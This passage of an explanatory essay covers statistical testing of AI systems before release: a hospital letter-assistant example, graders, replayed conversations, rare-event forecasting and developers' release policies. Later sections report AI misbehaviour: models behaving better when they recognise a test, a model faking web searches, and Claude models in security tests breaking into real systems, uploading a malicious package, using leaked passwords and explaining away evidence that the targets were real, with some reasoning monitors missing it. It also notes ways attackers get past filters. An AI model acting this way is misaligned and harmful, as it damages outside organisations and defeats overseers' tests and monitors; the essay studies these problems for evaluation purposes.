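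The third verdict prevents a short test from looking like a success. But an inconclusive result gives the reviewer no evidence beyond the test itself, and Bhardwaj expects some teams to accept such results. The hospital could let the reviewer respond to an inconclusive result by ordering more tests or narrowing the operating region, but not by approving the assistant. The coverage minimum has the same weakness as ODD coverage, because a tool counts as covered after a single use.

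Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials of shopping, customer support and programming agents with five language models, for $227 in total. In a comparison of testing methods, a fixed plan used 100 runs per check and cost about 29 cents on average, while a sequential test needed 22 runs and cost about 6 cents.

However, every agent in that comparison had a pass rate of 100%, and Bhardwaj didn't introduce any faults. The results show how quickly the sequential test clears an agent that never fails, but not whether it would detect one that had become worse. Twenty-two successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 13%, at 95% confidence.

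*AgentAssay* also compares how agents work, including which tools they use and how much they write. Bhardwaj reports 86% power for this method and 0% for pass/fail testing. There were no failures to detect, so the 86% can refer only to changes in behaviour. The tests included no deliberate changes, so it is unclear how many of the detected changes were false alarms. The reported cost saving of 100% comes from reusing records of earlier runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version has no such records, so testers still have to run it.

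Complex agents cost far more to test. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 per run, so running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Three hundred patients, five drafts each

The hospital wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of drafts contain a harmful error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. It chooses 300 recent discharges at random and has the assistant draft each letter five times. None of the 1,500 drafts contains a harmful error.

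If the 1,500 drafts were independent tests, they would rule out error rates above 0.2%. But they cover only 300 patients. Suppose the assistant always gives the wrong dose when a doctor changed it on the day of discharge. If none of the 300 patients had such a change, four more drafts per patient can't reveal the fault.

The table compares three assistants that each make a harmful error in 1% of drafts overall.

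| Where the errors occur | Chance of no errors with one draft per patient | Chance of no errors with five drafts per patient |
|---|---|---|
| In every draft for 1% of patients | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| In half the drafts for 2% of patients | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| In 1% of drafts for any patient | 4.9% | Less than 0.0001% |

The hospital doesn't know which pattern its assistant follows, so it has to allow for the first. The error-free test therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%, the same as one draft per patient would. Extra drafts help expose only errors that vary from draft to draft. They may not be new drafts, because some suppliers reuse stored answers to identical requests, as Bhardwaj warns.

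The same problem affects the margin of error when some drafts fail. If 12 of 1,500 drafts fail, the error rate is 0.8%. Its standard error is about 0.23 percentage points if the failures come from 12 different patients, but about 0.46 if they come from three patients with four each. The hospital can account for this by calculating an error rate for each patient and treating the 300 patients as the sample.

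Drafting one letter for each of 1,500 patients would give much stronger evidence about the overall error rate. The main drawback would be the extra time clinicians spend grading. If a clinician needs ten minutes to study a record and grade its letter, 300 patients take 50 hours and 1,500 take 250.

*AgentAssay* gives a separate verdict on each scenario. If all five drafts for each of the 300 patients were good, each interval would start at about 57%, so every verdict would be inconclusive at a threshold of 85%. Passing every scenario would take 22 good drafts per patient, or 6,600 in total. Requiring every scenario to pass also ignores how common each kind of patient is. The hospital could use this method for a few cases that the assistant must handle reliably, such as a severe penicillin allergy, and use the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

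### When another model does the grading

The hospital might save time by having a second language model grade the letters, but model graders can miss many failures, as they did in CoworkerBench. Bhardwaj multiplies the probability that the agent is right by the probability that the grader is right to get the observed pass rate, but this omits bad answers that the grader passes.

A fuller calculation needs two properties of the grader. Let e be the share of letters with a harmful error, d the share of those that the grader flags, and a the share of good letters that it flags by mistake. The share of all letters that it flags is then

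ed + (1 − e)a.

If 1% of letters are harmful, and the grader flags 70% of those and 2% of the good ones, it flags 2.68% of all letters. About three-quarters of these are false alarms. The hospital can calculate the true 1% if it knows both flagging rates exactly. But if it thinks the grader flags only 1% of good letters, it will estimate a harmful error rate of 2.4% and reject an assistant that meets its limit.

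A grader can give repeatable answers that are wrong. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance*, the same model wrote some of the scenarios and judged them all, and the paper warns that a model may favour its own work. A grader based on the same model as the letter assistant could also misread the same abbreviation and approve the resulting error.

Clinicians could read every flagged letter and a random sample of the rest, but to show that at most 1% of the unflagged letters are harmful, they would need to read 299 of them and find no harmful errors. For a test of this size, it makes more sense for clinicians to grade one letter per patient and for the model to screen the repeated drafts.

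### Leaked cases and changes in wording

A test is weaker if the model has already seen the test cases. Discharge letters are private, but a supplier might keep the records sent during one test and use them in training. Hospital staff can cause a similar problem by adjusting the assistant's instructions until all 300 letters are correct. If 100 of the 300 cases are familiar and the assistant always gets those right, the other 200 can rule out only error rates above about 1.5%.

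*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* included recent Vietnamese regulations partly because they were newer than most models' training data. The hospital can similarly test on patients discharged after the model's training ended, forbid the supplier to train on their records, and use new patients for each attempt at the gate.

Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answer. *AgentAssay* includes tests that replace "summarize" with "condense", reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text or present documents in a different order. The facts in a discharge letter shouldn't depend on the order the assistant reads the notes in, so testers can spot this fault without knowing what the letter should say. Bhardwaj reports how much the models' output length, cost and speed varied, but not how often a change of wording produced a wrong answer.

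How the hospital should test prompt wording depends on who writes the prompts. If the application always sends the model the same instructions, they are part of the approved version, and editing them creates a new version. If doctors type their own requests, the wording is part of the scenario distribution, so the test should use a random sample of real requests, including hurried and misspelled ones.

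### When the supplier changes the model

An application can get worse even when the organisation that runs it changes nothing. Bhardwaj describes an agent that sends 93% of customer enquiries to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the supplier updates the model without notice. Bhardwaj gives no source for these figures, but the hospital still has to plan for such an update.

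Both 2026 frameworks require new evidence for a new model. The certificate proposed in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* applies to one combination of code, model and ontology, and lapses if any of them changes. Bensalem and colleagues would keep the three layers but re-estimate all of the layers' probabilities.

The hospital should therefore buy access to a fixed version, with a contract that guarantees enough notice to test a replacement before the supplier withdraws the old one. If the replacement hasn't passed by then, doctors will have to write the letters themselves, so the hospital needs enough staff to do that.

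Daily checks can catch an unannounced change. Suppose 93% of letters normally need no correction, and the hospital grades 30 new letters a day and investigates if six or more need correcting. If the share fell to 71%, the first day's check would trigger an investigation about nine times in ten. False alarms would occur roughly once every two months. The hospital could also track the length of letters and the tools the assistant uses, without grading, and test the assistant if either changes suddenly.

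These checks are much less sensitive to rare, harmful errors. If an update raised the rate of harmful errors from 0.5% to 2%, more than half of the daily samples of 30 letters would still contain no harmful errors. To approve the updated model, the hospital would have to run the full gate again with about 300 new patients.

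## General-purpose models released for open-ended use

The hospital could test its letter assistant because it had decided what the assistant was for. A developer that releases a chatbot to the public can't test it the same way, because people will ask about tax, chest pain, school essays and explosives, and some will try to make it misbehave. Khlaaf considers it intractable to evaluate a model's risk without a defined operating region.

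That is true of a single verdict covering every use, but a developer can still estimate narrower quantities, such as how often a new model would misbehave if people asked it the same things they asked last month. To see how useful such estimates are, suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day.

### Similar questions, different results

Testers can't run every case, so they usually assume that untested cases will turn out much like the tested ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows how unreliable that assumption can be. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to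 calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right.

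If Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does better because it tends to fail the same questions every time. Those questions are hard to predict from the other questions in their group. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three accounted for 11 combined. A tester who picked only one of those three would have thought that the models could do this kind of task.

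As with CoworkerBench, these scores don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had failed. People answered the original versions of the questions correctly 90.8% of the time. They did worst on mathematics and reasoning, whereas 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Users therefore can't reliably predict where a model will fail from what they find easy themselves.

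A failure rate still has a clear meaning for a stated population of questions. For a chatbot that already has users, the obvious population is the questions those users have recently asked.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tested this approach on its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

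1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use its rate in the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the rates.

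The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of the models' use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at how often each kind occurred after release.

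They compared the replays with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that the previous model's rates would continue.

| What they predicted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rate would rise or fall, if it changed at least 1.5-fold | Difficult prompts | Replays right in 12 of 13 cases, difficult prompts in 7 |
| GPT-5.4's rates of banned content | Difficult prompts | Replays better in 6 of 9 categories |
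| All of GPT-5.4's rates | Previous model's rates | Replays better in 11 of 20 categories |
| GPT-5.4's rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | Previous model's rates | Replays better in 8 of 11 categories |

Replays are useful for spotting large changes, but across all 20 categories they were no more accurate on average than assuming nothing would change. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

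The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the developer had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed with a real rate more than three times the limit, because two cases in 100,000 replayed replies would have ruled out rates above about 6.3 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. A larger sample would have reduced the statistical uncertainty without correcting the error.

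The developer could allow for such errors by requiring a forecast 21 times below the limit. With no failures allowed, that would take about 630,000 replayed replies, which is feasible for a large company. But the next model's worst error could be larger than this one's.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which removed any difference in what people asked. The largest errors remained, and they came mainly from differences between the replay and the real service, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

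The mix of conversations still matters. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A much more capable model also attracts new uses that old conversations can't contain. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

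Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network access. They then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from imitations. It picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids and 50% expected for a perfect imitation. This shows that one model could not reliably distinguish the imitations from real sessions, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of how often agents misbehave.

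Outsiders cannot access private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. Even so, an independent auditor could use such data to check whether a developer's published rates are roughly plausible.

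### Harms too rare to sample

Some harms are too rare for a replay to catch reliably. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure, but the invented chatbot would produce about ten a day. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need to replay 30 million conversations without a failure, using a grader that never missed one.

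Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text. They then convert each probability p into a score,

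ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and find that the highest scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers.

Suppose the developer finds that the worst prompt in 100 typically has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line through those two points gives these forecasts:

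| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the others must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

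The forecasts also cover the chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts, which can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. A million prompts, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

A forecast like this could give a developer good reason to delay a release, because it can reveal a danger before anyone has seen an example, but it is a poor basis for approving one. The method gives no confidence limit. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to the invented chatbot's first day is a hundred-thousandfold increase. Most of them measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. The forecasts also assume that users'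 prompts will keep coming from the same distribution.

Two methods from 2026 apply rare-event techniques already used in driving. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The method adjusts a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answers. But each estimate applies to one prompt, so a developer would still need to know how often people send prompts like it. The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original, or the estimate will miss some failures.

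The other method, described by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses a form of splitting. It turns random numbers into strings of words, sends these to the model as prompts, and concentrates on the ones that produce increasingly extreme answers. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers estimated how often 12 models would write far too much and how often ten of them would repeat themselves endlessly. However, the estimates changed substantially when a different model generated the prompts, and the researchers say the results don't show how often the behaviour would occur in service. The method measures rare events efficiently, but someone still has to supply a realistic distribution of prompts.

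### Users who look for failures

Past conversations are a poor guide to what a user will type when deliberately looking for a weakness. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. Ordinary users would rarely enter such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it and post it online. Its frequency then depends on how many people copy it.

Attackers can also resend the same prompt. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A refusal rate of 99% therefore offers little protection against a patient attacker unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and blocks the account.

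A developer can still measure how well a model resists particular attackers with particular resources. It might report that 50 experts, each working for 40 hours, found no method that reliably got past the safeguards. That is useful evidence about similar attackers, but the 2,000 hours can't be treated as independent samples because the experts may all try the same ideas. Real attackers will also have more time and will learn from one another. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no test before release can bound the behaviour of an adversary who stays inactive until approval.

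### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9–100% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |

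Conventional tests often gave themselves away by their format, for instance by setting exam-style questions.

A large test could be almost worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests without a failure, only 100 would be informative. The results would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, although they would seem to rule out rates above 0.03%.

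The experiment doesn't show that models behave this way, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested 26.8% of the time, far less than 99% but far more than the 0.018% in real conversations. Models may also notice a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. Replaying past conversations is a good remedy for common kinds of misbehaviour, because the conversations look real. Replays help less with dangerous situations that are very rare in past traffic, since testers have to invent those.

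### Tests that weren't isolated

Conversely, a model can mistake the real world for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each test had a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

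In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked passwords that the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that they had explained away strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission to attack.

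Because the connection was open, the testers were wrong about the region they were testing in. They thought they were sampling behaviour in a sealed simulation, where a mistake would hurt nobody. Saying that a test is isolated is a safety claim, so someone independent should check it before the test begins.

The incidents also show that an average is a poor guide to behavior in a dangerous situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of security tests and found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the same model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Those figures are uncertain as well, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

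Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one but expects that other gaps remain. It says that designing tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem. It considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack.

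### What release decisions depend on

The leading developers base their most important release decisions on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and, if so, whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level, rather than on measured failure rates.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns systems that could automate or greatly speed up research. A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use such weapons. The policy recommends that the developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes automatic filters,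 access controls and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards.

The policy contains a few numbers, but none is a maximum failure rate. For example, the research threshold can depend on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

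Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were closer to a gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but a developer's decision now depends partly on what its competitors do, which no test of its own model can measure.

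A developer can justify releasing a model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the model shows no new worrying tendencies and isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This "no worse than" argument is only as sound as the earlier judgement. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three security incidents, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart.

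OpenAI also begins with capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because the model reached that level, OpenAI had to strengthen safeguards during development and before release. It released the model on 3 September with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests in the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) and added an appendix about always-on agents that run on the same model. In a statistical gate, a new use like that would need its own test.

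The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed the same pattern. It defined critical capability levels and called for a review of the safety case before the public launch of a model that had reached one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further on how developers should test. Signatories with the most capable models must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, and may add estimates of risk. Their evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, bring out a model's full abilities and guard against models that deliberately underperform. In most cases, they must involve independent evaluators. Each developer must define and justify its own acceptable level of risk.

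When the harm would be catastrophic, it makes sense to assess capability first. If a model can't help design a weapon, no prompt will make it do so, and testers don't need to know what people will ask. But it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since testers may have failed to bring it out. If the model has the ability, the release decision depends on safeguards, and random sampling can't estimate how often those will fail against determined attackers.

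A model and its safeguards, like an aircraft's two control channels, can also fail together, so a developer can't assume that their failures are independent. Anthropic found that new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably.

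Measured rates would work better for common and less severe harms. A developer could set a limit for each kind of misbehaviour, forecast the new model's rates by testing it on replayed conversations, and publish both the forecasts and the rates measured after release. OpenAI already has this method, and Williams and colleagues say its estimates can inform a release decision. Fixed limits would make some of those estimates binding on that decision.

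### Staged access

Developers can recover some of the benefits of a closed region by limiting who may use a model and what it may do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI also restricted Astra at launch, allowing defensive work such as checking code for flaws but blocking the creation of attacks, and plans to open more advanced functions to trusted users later.

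A restricted first stage limits harm, as it does for the shuttle, and gives the developer real conversations to study. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot first goes to 10,000 approved users who each have 20 conversations a day, for a total of six million over 30 days. If the developer checks them all and finds no severe failure, it can rule out failure rates above one in two million for those users, provided the conversations are close to independent. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in two million would still allow 50 severe failures a day.

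The approved users also differ from the public. Security professionals may ask harder technical questions than most people, but they have more to lose if they misuse the model. A month without incidents among them is good evidence about accidents in professional work but weak evidence about attacks. Each wider release brings in a new population, as removing the operator does for the shuttle, so the developer should decide beforehand what evidence would justify each one.

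People can also get past the boundary. A filter has to recognise a forbidden request in any wording or language, even when a user splits it into several harmless-looking parts, and someone can steal an approved user's account. As long as the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can test for these weaknesses and narrow access again if it finds one. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back.
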